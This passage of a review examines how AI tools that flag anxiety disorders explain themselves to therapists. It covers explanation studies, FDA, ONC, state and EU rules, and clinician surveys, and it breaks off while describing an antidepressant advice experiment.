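In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed explanation formats with clinicians. Their system, based on 943 transcripts of a standard interview from 24 clinics, estimates whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. It divides each transcript into 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, and a language model briefly summarizes each part in the third person. A smaller model then classifies the summaries, and SHAP calculates which words contributed most to the classification. The system was just over 90% accurate, although 84% of the transcripts came from people labelled high-risk.

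The researchers asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven ways of presenting the result, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable). The standard SHAP chart of single words scored 2.18, a transcript with coloured words scored 2.50, and a chart of symptom areas scored 3.71. Formats with sentences scored between 4.08 and 4.32. The highest-scoring format combined the symptom chart with a short narrative and a quotation. The differences among the formats with sentences were not statistically significant, so the study supports readable text more than any one layout. The questionnaire introduced the system as "very exciting", which may have encouraged favourable ratings of the new formats.

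Those ratings measure preference. Nobody diagnosed a case with and without the explanations, and the questions didn't cover whether the narratives were true. An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted the interviews. In the paper's example, the narrative describes intense guilt at least once a week, but the accompanying quotation expresses regret and doesn't mention how often it occurs. The rest of the interview may support the claim, but a clinician can't tell from the quotation.

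The quotations also played no direct part in the prediction, though the words may be genuine. The classifier received only the summaries, and another language model chose the quotations afterwards. That model was instructed to find a quotation that clearly illustrated the symptom, so it had no reason to pick a remark that counted against the symptom. One clinician asked whether the system had used the full transcript or only a summary, which readers need to know to interpret the quotations.

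PIFU is meant to measure the plausibility, informativeness, faithfulness and utility of written explanations separately. Priyadarshana and colleagues describe a study in which 12 psychologists and psychiatrists rate 200 explanations of posts about depression and anxiety. The clinicians score each explanation from 1 to 5 for consistency, reliability and professionalism, and write a comment of up to 100 words. The paper gives formulas for calculating plausibility, informativeness and utility from these scores, and a separate calculation for faithfulness that doesn't use clinicians' opinions. But it reports no ratings, so it provides no evidence yet of what clinicians think.

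Judging faithfulness separately from clinicians' opinions is sensible, because a language model can write convincing reasons for any conclusion it is given. The PIFU prompt supplies the conclusion with the words "This example shows signs of depression because…". High ratings for the resulting text would show that the model writes well, but not that the post came from someone with depression.

In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built a dashboard around 276 recorded interviews that shows an AI system's estimates of depression and PTSD beside the evidence. One panel lists timestamped quotations from the patient's answers, sorted into categories such as avoidance and negative statements about oneself. Clinicians can use it to look for evidence for and against the estimate, then accept, raise or lower the estimate, or defer the decision.

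A computer program made all 480,000 decisions in the paper, using a rule the researchers wrote to imitate psychologists. The rule starts with a 70% chance of accepting the estimate if the risk score is high, and a smaller chance otherwise. It then adds a general leaning, such as towards caution, and some random variation. As published, the rule doesn't use the quotations, so the experiment can't show whether they help anyone reject a wrong estimate.

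Its main result was that an extra confirmation click before an override raised acceptance by about 23 percentage points. The program produces this effect by design, because it changes an override to an acceptance whenever the chance of that override falls below a set level. Higher acceptance is also desirable only when the AI system is right. Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that simulated clinicians lack the full reasoning of real experts, and propose using the platform to prepare for studies with people.

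### An accurate rationale that misleads

For the invented client, the system might write, "GAD is probable. The client cannot control her worry ('I can't switch off about the job'), sleeps badly and scores 13 on the GAD-7." The quotation is exact, the match to criterion B is reasonable, and the other facts are correct. But the rationale leaves out "I wasn't like this before the summer", which suggests that her worry hasn't lasted the six months criterion A requires. It also doesn't mention that the remark it quotes is only about her job, while criterion A requires worry about several things.

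Made-up figures show how much the omission matters. Suppose that GAD and adjustment disorder were equally likely before the session, and that 60% of clients with either condition would say something like "I can't switch off about the job". That remark leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Now suppose that 10% of clients with GAD and 60% of those with adjustment disorder would say that they weren't like this until a few months ago. If the client says this too, the odds of GAD against adjustment disorder fall to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. A therapist who saw only the first remark would still put the probability of GAD at 50%, or higher if the word "probable" influenced them.

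A supporting quotation is weak evidence if the system searched for it. In an hour-long session, most distressed people say something that resembles uncontrolled worry. If a search would find a suitable remark for 95% of clients with GAD and 80% of those without it, finding one multiplies the odds of GAD by only about 1.2. The system therefore has to search just as hard for remarks that count against the diagnosis and show them too, so the therapist can tell whether one-sided evidence comes from the client or from the way the system searched.

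Remarks that count against the diagnosis also need interpretation, since the threat to the client's job may only have worsened an older worry. The system can't tell from the transcript whether it did, but showing the remark gives the therapist a reason to ask.

Evidence for and against still leaves out what nobody discussed. A full display for this client would need a third column:

| DSM criterion | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not assessed |
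|---|---|---|---|
| A. Excessive worry about several things for six months | Worry about her job | "I wasn't like this before the summer"; no other worry mentioned | Earlier worry; worry about money, health or family |
| B. Hard to control | "I can't switch off about the job" | None found | Whether she can ever set the worry aside |
| C. Three of six symptoms | Poor sleep | None found | The other five |
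| D. Distress or impairment | Five GP visits, depending on the reason | None found | Her work and home life |
| E. No physical cause | None found | Palpitations, which could have one | Thyroid, caffeine, medication |
| F. No better explanation | None found | Onset when her job came under threat, which fits adjustment disorder | Depression, panic attacks |

A written rationale has to distinguish symptoms marked "none found" from those marked "not assessed", just as a health record distinguishes "absent" from "not recorded". If the rationale mentions only poor sleep, the clinician can't tell whether the client denied muscle tension or nobody asked about it.

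The system can also compute the result from the table, which would make the last step of the explanation faithful. Since the DSM requires all six criteria, the result is "criteria met" only if the system marks all six as met, "criteria not met" if it marks any as not met, and "undetermined" otherwise. For this client, the present evidence on duration gives "criteria not met". If she then told the therapist that she had worried about many things for years, criterion A could change to met, and the result would become "undetermined" until someone assessed the rest. How the model chose each mark would remain hidden, but the therapist can check each one against the session.

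Researchers have begun to build these distinctions into their systems. The report format in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) separates what a patient denied from what nobody assessed. It lists supporting evidence, contradictory evidence and unresolved requirements for each possible diagnosis, and it lets the system give no diagnosis. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, includes instructions to diagnose only if the evidence is sufficient and otherwise to state exactly what is missing. The report format has so far been tested on simulated patients, each with a single intended diagnosis, whereas most people with GAD have at least one other disorder.

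A six-row, three-column table takes longer to read than a sentence, and several of the clinicians who rated CHiRPE's formats asked for shorter text. For this client, the system could keep the full table a click away and show two lines beside the flag: "Against GAD: four months, one worry. Not assessed: thyroid, other worries, effect on daily life."

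## What developers must tell clinicians about the tool

A therapist needs facts about the tool itself as well as an explanation of each flag. Two tools could give the invented client the same flag, "probable GAD, 0.78", with the same quotation and bar chart. One was trained on structured interviews with therapy clients, and its developer has tested it at three other clinics. The other was trained on billing codes from one hospital's records, and nobody has tested it anywhere else. Her therapist has good reason to give the first tool's flag more weight, but neither explanation would reveal the difference, because each covers only how the client's data led to the flag.

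### Eight facts and the questions they answer

| Fact about the tool | Question it answers for the invented client |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Did the developer build it to screen GP patients or to help diagnose people already in therapy? |
| Label | Does 0.78 predict a diagnosis, a billing code or the GAD-7 score she already has? |
| Training population | How common was GAD among those people, and did any of them have an adjustment disorder? |
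| Inputs | Can the tool use the date her worry began, or a thyroid result? |
| Validation | Has anyone tested it on clients at a service like this one? |
| Accuracy by subgroup | How often does it miss GAD, or wrongly flag it, in women of about 41? |
| Known failures | Does it tend to mistake recent stress or a physical illness for GAD? |
| Last update | Is this the version that the developer tested? |

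In practice, the label matters most, because the other answers hardly matter if the tool only predicts a GAD-7 score that the therapist already has. The training population matters next, because clinicians need its base rate to adjust the 0.78 figure for another setting.

Developers should tell clinicians when the tool was last updated. A company that builds its tool on another firm's language model may replace that model without any visible change for the therapist. Lin's depression study showed how much scores can depend on the choice of model, so test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. A version number on each flag would let the therapist check whether the version in use is the one that was tested.

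Clinicians won't read all this before every session. One person at the clinic can read it before the clinic buys the tool, and the screen can show only the two or three items relevant to the client.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose a disorder can count as one. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains how it interprets the exemption. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

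1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or body sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations, and does not issue a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

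The FDA counts psychologists and clinical social workers as health care professionals, along with anyone else whom a state licenses, registers or certifies to provide health care. The test therefore applies to a tool that a licensed therapist uses to flag GAD. A tool that gives its recommendations to clients rather than to clinicians can't qualify for the exemption.

The first criterion separates tools that analyse sound from tools that analyse words. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences. By the same reasoning, a system that flags GAD from pitch and pauses would be a device. A system that uses questionnaire answers, health records and a transcript has a better case for exemption, though the guidance doesn't cover therapy transcripts.

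The second criterion requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Poor sleep easily meets this criterion, but vaccination status, one of the two strongest inputs in the French student model, would be much harder to justify.

The third criterion is the hardest for a flag such as "probable GAD, 0.78" to meet. The FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses as a recommendation, but treats a specific diagnostic output as a device function. When only one option is clinically appropriate, it makes an allowance and does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include software that names a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable. An adjustment disorder is not improbable for this client, so a flag that names only GAD seems to fall outside the allowance.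 The FDA extends the allowance to software that predicts future cardiovascular events, so a developer could argue that 0.78 is also a risk estimate, although this flag concerns a disorder the client may have now. Either way, the criterion gives developers a reason to show the plausible diagnoses together.

### What "independently review the basis" involves

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends both documentation and information about the individual patient. The documentation covers most of the table above:

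- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- the general method, such as statistical modelling or AI
- the data behind the method, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether those people resemble their own patients
- the results of validation studies, including any groups in which performance varies widely or nobody has tested it

The software should display the relevant facts about the individual patient and what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected inputs. For the invented client, it could note beside the flag that her thyroid was never tested. The FDA also says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

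Two of the FDA's examples show how strict the test can be. In the first, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling gives the intended use and the size of the training data, 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software still fails because the clinician can't see which inputs it used, how the developer kept the training and test data separate, or which key variables influenced the result. In the second, software ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies, and it identifies the inputs it took from the patient's record. It fails because the clinician can't open the full study reports or see which studies best matched the patient.

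Even so, a developer can choose not to meet the criterion, which is a condition for avoiding device regulation. A tool that doesn't meet it is a device and must satisfy the FDA's device requirements, unless the agency decides not to enforce them. The guidance is not binding, and developers may find another way to enable independent review.

The guidance also doesn't ask developers to show that an explanation is faithful. An unfaithful rationale that matched the client's remarks to each DSM criterion would still look like the logic the FDA wants clinicians to see. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but this would show only whether clinicians can understand and use the display. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticizes the revision for not addressing AI, which the guidance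 mentions only in a list of possible methods. Covington also notes that the FDA still hasn't clarified when a decision is "time-critical", which rules out exemption. That matters little for GAD, because a therapist can assess it over several weeks.

### The federal rule on predictive tools, and its repeal

In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized a second federal rule, which dealt directly with documentation. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Developers take part voluntarily, but clinicians who treat Medicare patients can lose income if their software is not certified. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

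ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces the regulation, which lists 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. They include the tool's intended use and patients, uses the developer cautions against, known risks, who was in the training data, how the developer tested for accuracy and fairness, and how often it updates the tool. All 31 describe the tool as a whole, and none requires an explanation of why it flagged a particular patient.

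The list had two gaps that matter for GAD. First, no attribute specifically covered the label the model was trained to predict, so a developer could describe the output as "probability of GAD" without disclosing that the model had learned to predict a questionnaire score. Second, a developer could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as not available, including external validation, accuracy and fairness in outside data and in the clinic's own data, effects on patients' outcomes, and the schedule for updates and corrections. A therapist might therefore have found blanks where she most needed answers, though a visible blank is still useful because it shows that nobody has supplied the evidence.

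The rule also applied only to tools that a record developer supplied as part of a certified product, which ONC interpreted to include tools built by another company. It did not cover a GAD tool that a therapist bought separately, or any tool in uncertified practice software. Even in certified products, the developer only had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", which might not include the therapist. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC advised clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

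ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. It proposed the change in December 2025, as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. After many objections it removed only 14, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that it still removed the source attributes. The final rule was published on 28 October 2026, and their removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. The rule also ends the duty to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools.

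ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review. These reports are weak evidence that the information had no value, because developers had an interest in ending the requirement, and a rule that guaranteed access only to a limited set of users was unlikely to produce wide readership. One informed reader who decides whether a clinic buys a tool can also protect many clients. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison fits because a nutrition label can be useful even to shoppers who read it only once.

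Developers may continue to provide the information voluntarily. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts and market expectations instead, and advises health care providers to review their software agreements. A large hospital can negotiate these agreements more easily than a therapist in private practice.

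The final rule keeps a requirement for software to collect clinicians' feedback, but only on "evidence-based" tools, which apply published research or guidelines. An alert for every GAD-7 score of 10 or more would probably count as one. The rule doesn't require software to let therapists record why they rejected a trained model's flag, even though these records would help a developer find the tool's failures.

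### State laws on AI in therapy

State laws mostly regulate what the therapist may do with AI. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work and for supplementary tasks such as keeping records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. If a therapist wants to use AI for supplementary tasks in a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of the tool's purpose and give consent.

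The Act also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". GAD may or may not count as a mental state in this sense, but a system that infers it from a client's words comes close to the prohibited use. If the ban applies, explaining the flag well would not make it lawful. Using AI to add up a client's GAD-7 answers seems much less likely to break the ban. The Act does not require the developer to document the tool or explain a flag.

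Texas took a more permissive approach in 2025. Its Senate Bill 1188 lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. The law does not require an explanation of the individual result either.

### The European Union

EU medical device rules cover AI tools that flag GAD. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that provides information for diagnostic decisions in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale. The AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as "high-risk" if it is itself a medical device and needs such an assessment.

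Article 13 of the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include its performance for particular groups and information about the training and test data. These requirements cover most of the eight facts in the table. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, but neither article explicitly requires a reason for each flag.

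Article 86 creates a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but it covers only the systems in a separate list, Annex III. That list includes emergency triage but not diagnostic software in general. A tool that infers anxiety from the sound of a client's voice might be on the list as emotion recognition, whereas one that analyses only a transcript probably isn't. The person affected by the decision holds this right and would claim it from the clinic, so a therapist might have to explain the decision to a client without having received an explanation from the developer.

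These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. For now, a European therapist has to rely on the device's instructions for use.

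### Whether the information exists

Developers can disclose only what has been measured, and research on AI in mental health often omits measurements a therapist would want. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from 2013 to 2024. Only seven had audited their systems for fairness or bias, and six addressed compliance with laws or regulations. Eighteen concerned major depression, while five fell into a category that combined anxiety, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. These were research papers, and companies may test their products more or less thoroughly.

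A clinic can still ask a developer the eight questions before signing a contract, and request notice whenever the model changes. Short answers can be enough. If the developer of the invented client's tool replied "label: GAD-7 score of 10 or more; external validation: none", her therapist could disregard the 0.78 and return to the questionnaire.

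## What mental health clinicians say they need

Clinicians give researchers conflicting answers about what they want from an AI tool. Some want to know why a system reached its conclusion, while others seem to care more about whether it is right. Most of this research concerns tools in general, or tools for other jobs such as writing notes. The most detailed evidence on explanations comes from the Danish online clinic where psychologists tried PrISM, the model with readable weights that chooses among four treatments.

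### Five psychologists with a tool in hand

Kelly (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen the clinic's applicants. In sessions of up to an hour, each psychologist read an invented patient's questionnaire answers and gave an assessment, then ran PrISM and explored its prediction while thinking aloud. One of the four patients had low mood and social anxiety, one had depression and features of GAD, one had panic disorder, and one had a fear of bridges and heights. Kelly, the interviewer, had also designed the model and its screen. A second researcher, who practises in psychology, analysed the transcripts separately.

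For each treatment, the screen showed a violin plot, a shape that is thickest at the probabilities the model gave most often over 100 repeated predictions. The shape is compact when the predictions were similar and stretched when they varied. The psychologists kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", which Kelly had defined beforehand, but they read the plots correctly. One looked for the "round bit" and checked where it was on the scale. Another thought a probability of 70% would be enough if the uncertainty was low, and wanted the team to review any case in which the shapes overlapped too much.

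The psychologists moved back and forth between the patient's record and the charts of inputs for and against each treatment. Kelly reports that seeing both sides made the model's reasoning resemble a screener's, though one psychologist said it did not resemble a clinician's.

The explanation helped most with the patient who feared bridges. His questionnaire totals were all low, so the psychologists had little evidence to work from. PrISM predicted specific phobia, mainly because he had answered yes when asked whether he had a phobia. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer. An explanation like this is useful even to someone who distrusts the model, because the answer is in the record regardless of the model's prediction. One psychologist, though, recognized the phobia from the violin plot.

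All five clinicians missed having the patients' own words. Applicants to the clinic also describe their problems in free text, which PrISM does not use, and one psychologist said that most of the information comes from that text. Another described applications in which the scores clearly indicate depression but the text shows that the person has applied for the wrong thing. The invented client's remark "I wasn't like this before the summer" would likewise not appear in any questionnaire total.

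The psychologists also questioned inputs that had no obvious connection to the treatment they predicted. When an explanation included personal details such as demographics, one psychologist complained that it "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". It is reasonable to ask for that story, but someone would still have to test whatever the developer supplied.

The clinicians were willing to let the tool send clear cases on to an interview, where a psychologist would assess the person, but not to let it make a diagnosis or turn anyone away. They also wanted it to take suicide risk into account, and one pointed out that it did not show how severe a disorder was. Another explained that a wrong "yes" is also a problem, because a patient may spend an hour opening up to an interviewer, only to be rejected because of something already written in the application.

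### Agreement as a reason for trust

One of the Danish psychologists said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," but then wondered whether both might be wrong. Agreement was especially weak evidence here because PrISM was trained on the treatment choices of this clinic's psychologists and would tend to repeat their mistakes.

None of the four cases contained a planted error, so the interviews can't show whether the explanations would help clinicians notice one. With the first patient, an undecided psychologist adopted PrISM's prediction early on. That may have been sensible, but the psychologist might have done the same with a wrong prediction. The participants saw no figures for the model's accuracy during the session, and wanted such evidence before relying on it in practice. Four of the five had already tried generative AI privately and were cautiously optimistic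 about it. Kelly acknowledges that more sceptical clinicians might have judged the same screen more harshly, and that five people from one clinic may not represent others.

Another limitation of the study is that PrISM uses the GAD-7 as an input but does not predict GAD, so it could not compare GAD with depression for the patient who had features of both. One psychologist saw generalized anxiety listed among the reasons for predicting panic disorder and thought that made sense. The interviews therefore show how clinicians read this type of display, but not what they would need to accept or reject a flag for GAD.

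In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools in Health Care*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of interviews, with 20 clinicians, 20 developers, 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers. Computer perception tools infer a person's behaviour or state from data such as a phone's location, movements recorded by a wearable device, or the sound of a voice. Here too, six of the clinicians said they would trust outputs that matched their existing beliefs and experience, and eight wanted outputs to match other sources they trusted.

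Rai and colleagues see some value in clinicians comparing an output with other knowledge, because they can catch an absurd one. But they also warn that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing belief, could defeat the purpose of a tool meant to detect what clinicians overlook. The Danish phobia case suggests a partial solution. PrISM's prediction surprised the psychologists, but they could check the reason for it in the record, so they didn't have to choose between their own impression and the prediction.

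### Criteria and cut-offs

The clinicians in these interviews asked more often how a tool classifies people than which data it uses. Six of the 20 wanted clear classification criteria, and one asked, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" That clinician would accept an established standard such as the DSM criteria, but wanted a justification for any threshold the tool computed. Seven wanted evidence of accuracy and validation.

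Only one clinician asked to see the variables that contributed to an output, although the paper's text presents this as a general concern among clinicians. The interviews were open, so the count includes only those who raised the subject, and some of the other 19 might have agreed if asked directly. The sample was also unusual, since 17 of the 20 clinicians were researchers or developers as well.

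The question about cut-offs applies to both of the invented client's scores. Her GAD-7 score of 13 is above a cut-off of 10, and many studies have measured the error rates at that cut-off. The system gave her a probability of 0.78, which is above its cut-off of 0.50, but that cut-off may just be the software's default. Her therapist could judge it if the developer stated how many cases of GAD the system misses, and how many false alarms it raises, at 0.50 and at one or two other cut-offs.

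### A survey that put prediction first

The main evidence against a strong demand for explanations comes from Fischer, Mann and colleagues (2025), in *AI for mental health*. They interviewed eight clinicians and used the answers to write a 24-item questionnaire on how important various details would be in an AI system's prediction about a patient. Forty-five other clinicians responded: 16 psychiatrists, 15 psychotherapists, six psychiatric residents, and eight psychologists, four of them still in training.

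| Detail | Share rating it "very important" |
|---|---|
| Suicidality | 73% |
| Severity of symptoms | 64% |
| Central symptoms | 62% |
| Exact accuracy of the prediction | 27% |
| Treatment recommendations | 18% |
| Network graph of symptoms | 16% |

Fischer and colleagues conclude that clinicians value accurate prediction above interpretability. The claim about interpretability seems to be based on clinicians' low ratings for network graphs and treatment recommendations, neither of which explains a prediction. A network graph shows symptoms as points and joins related ones with lines. A clinician may find such a graph useless and still want to know why a system flagged a client. The clinicians did value information about central symptoms, those that keep a depression going, which is closer to an explanation than the graph is. The ratings are better evidence that clinicians want something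 quick to read than that they don't want reasons.

Lack of confidence in the accuracy of current tools concerned 73% of the clinicians, and they typically wanted about 80% accuracy before they would trust a prediction. Yet only 27% considered the exact accuracy very important. These answers may be consistent if clinicians want somebody to establish a tool's accuracy before they start using it, but don't need to see the figure with every result. Fischer and colleagues suggest instead that the low rating may reflect discomfort with opaque outputs.

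An 80% threshold would be a poor standard for GAD because a system that never flagged anyone would meet it wherever the disorder is uncommon. Fischer and colleagues describe the threshold as an intuitive benchmark, and 44% of the respondents reported no formal knowledge of AI. Almost all of the clinicians considered sleep quality suitable for improving predictions, more than any other source of extra data, but poor sleep does little to distinguish GAD from depression.

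### What psychotherapists and counsellors want

Recent studies of therapists mostly concern generative AI, which produces text on request, and they find that therapists mainly want control over it. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026), in *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, interviewed 18 American psychotherapists from January to May 2025. Those who used generative AI mainly used it for tasks such as drafting notes, writing worksheets and brainstorming. They trusted it as long as they could steer it, review the result and delete whatever they disliked, which the researchers call the "hand on the wheel" rule. They trusted it less when a task involved high-stakes clinical judgement. Before being interviewed, participants who had never used generative AI received a web page about its clinical uses and ethics, which may have influenced their answers.

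A therapist who was in the session can correct a draft note sentence by sentence, but can't do the same with a diagnostic flag that gives only a score, such as 0.78. To offer similar control, the system would have to let the therapist change the evidence behind the flag, for example by entering the date when the worry began or marking a quotation as irrelevant, and then see the new result.

In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), therapists wanted AI-generated insights about clients' homework labelled as suggestions, so that the interpretation remained theirs. By that standard, "consider GAD" would be better than "probable GAD". The researchers recommend further work on linking each insight to its source data and on prompting therapists to verify the important ones.

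The largest recent study, *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 766 mental health professionals between January and March 2026 and analysed the free-text comments that 354 of them left. The commenters generally accepted AI for documentation and educational material but rejected it for therapy itself. A smaller group used it to reflect on cases, and some feared that routine use would erode their clinical reasoning. None of the 11 subthemes concerned the reasons for an AI system's output, but the survey had invited "any comments about this topic or the survey" without asking about explanations. Nearly all the commenters (345 of 354) worked in high-income countries, and they were older than those who left no comment.

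These comments don't settle whether therapists would welcome an AI system that flags disorders, because flagging is neither paperwork nor therapy. Some probably would. In a survey reported in *Investigating psychotherapists’ attitudes towards artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, therapists who favoured using AI for diagnosis also had a more positive attitude to it overall. Therapists who worry about losing their skills may find a display of what nobody has assessed more acceptable than a finished argument for GAD, because it leaves the reasoning to them.

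### Why the answers differ

How much explanation clinicians need depends largely on the task. If an alert warns of possible suicide risk, a clinician can ask the patient about it without knowing what triggered the alert. Deciding between GAD and adjustment disorder requires reasons, because the same worry can occur in both. The Danish psychologists were sorting applications, and one expected to look only at the violin plots unless a case was unclear. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI to Support Clinical Decision-Making in the Management of Multiple Long-Term Conditions* covered recommendations such as which antidepressant to prescribe. Nine of the 20 professionals said that an explanation would give them more confidence, especially if the suggestion was unfamiliar. They were not mental health specialists, but a therapist who sees an unexpected flag is in much the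 same position.

Counsellors and psychiatrists also assess people differently. According to *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools Based on Natural Language Interaction* (2025), counsellors rely mainly on psychological assessment criteria, while psychiatrists rely on diagnostic systems. The counsellors described listening and offering emotional support once they had established the main complaint. An explanation that quotes the client's exact words might therefore be more useful to counsellors, and one that lists criteria more useful to psychiatrists, although the study did not compare explanations. Psychiatrists may also have priorities for AI other than diagnosis. Those surveyed for *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* ranked medical documentation as its most important clinical use.

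Clinicians looking at a working tool notice problems that they would be unlikely to mention in a survey. One Danish psychologist saw that the tool's bar chart of questionnaire totals could mislead, because the questionnaires had different maximum scores and a longer bar did not necessarily mean a worse problem. But a working tool can also focus attention on what it displays, and clinicians who have never seen one may think more freely about what is missing.

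The wording of a question can also change the answer. For *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health in Germany* (2025), mental health specialists rated a list of possible obstacles to using AI. Explainability was among the highest-rated, along with confidentiality and the risk of harmful or incorrect decisions. A clinician could see unexplained answers from a chatbot as an obstacle and still have no use for a network graph, so this result does not necessarily contradict that of Fischer and colleagues, whose respondents were also German-speaking.

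### Wanting an explanation, trusting it and judging better with it

Evidence that clinicians want explanations doesn't establish that explanations increase their trust or improve their decisions. The surveys and interviews record what clinicians want and what they believe would earn their trust. The Danish study also observed psychologists' trust growing as they used PrISM. None of this research compared clinicians' decisions with and without explanations, so it doesn't show whether explanations improve those decisions.

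An explanation can be useful even when it lowers a clinician's trust. Kelly cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations raised clinicians' trust in some studies and had no effect or lowered it in others. If an explanation showed that the invented client's 0.78 came mostly from a GAD-7 score her therapist had already seen, the therapist should trust the flag less, but a developer who counted only increases in trust would record that as a failure.

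Suppose two therapists see a patient flagged for generalized anxiety disorder (GAD), with her remark "I can't switch off about the job" quoted as the explanation. One already suspects GAD, takes the quotation as confirmation and rates the explanation excellent. The other suspects an adjustment disorder and rates it weak because the remark concerns only her job. Their ratings would differ because of their prior beliefs, so the average would not show whether the explanation helped either of them. To test that, researchers would have to include flags they know to be wrong, show them to some clinicians with an explanation and to others without one, and compare how often each group rejects them.

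## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong flags

An explanation helps therapists judge flags if it leads them to accept more correct flags and fewer wrong ones. Making them trust every flag more isn't enough, because they will then accept more of both. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance. It stems from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over evidence against it.

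No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong flags for generalized anxiety disorder (GAD). Even a 2026 review for psychologists, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, takes its evidence of automation bias from medicine. In the closest experiments, psychiatrists chose antidepressants and clinicians diagnosed autism. Most of the others concern skin conditions, respiratory failure or medical images.

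### Accepting right flags is only half the test

An explanation can raise average accuracy without helping people catch the AI's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants received AI advice with or without a written rationale. They followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with the rationale and 69.9% without it, a significant gain. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with the rationale and 40.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

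The value of such a gain depends on how often the flags are right. Where 5% of people have GAD, only about 21 in 100 GAD-7 flags are right. If therapists behaved like these participants, a rationale would lead them to accept one more of the 21 right flags but leave two more of the 79 wrong flags uncorrected (49 instead of 47). In most experiments with clinicians, at least half of the advice is right, so the average results make AI advice look more helpful than it would be where most flags are wrong.

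Clinicians' opinions of a tool are a poor measure of whether they reject its wrong flags. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of a depressed patient's notes. They gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written the summary, whether or not its content was correct. If they acted on that preference, they would reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

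### Right and wrong advice on antidepressants

The best-known experiment in mental health is by Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation that looked like the output of a machine-learning model but had been chosen by the researchers. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0), and clinicians received the score of the drug they picked.

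Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The "placebo" explanation was only a note that the advice was based on diagnosis codes. The feature-based explanation highlighted four facts from the patient's history. The heuristic-based explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The clinicians' average score without any advice was 0.357.

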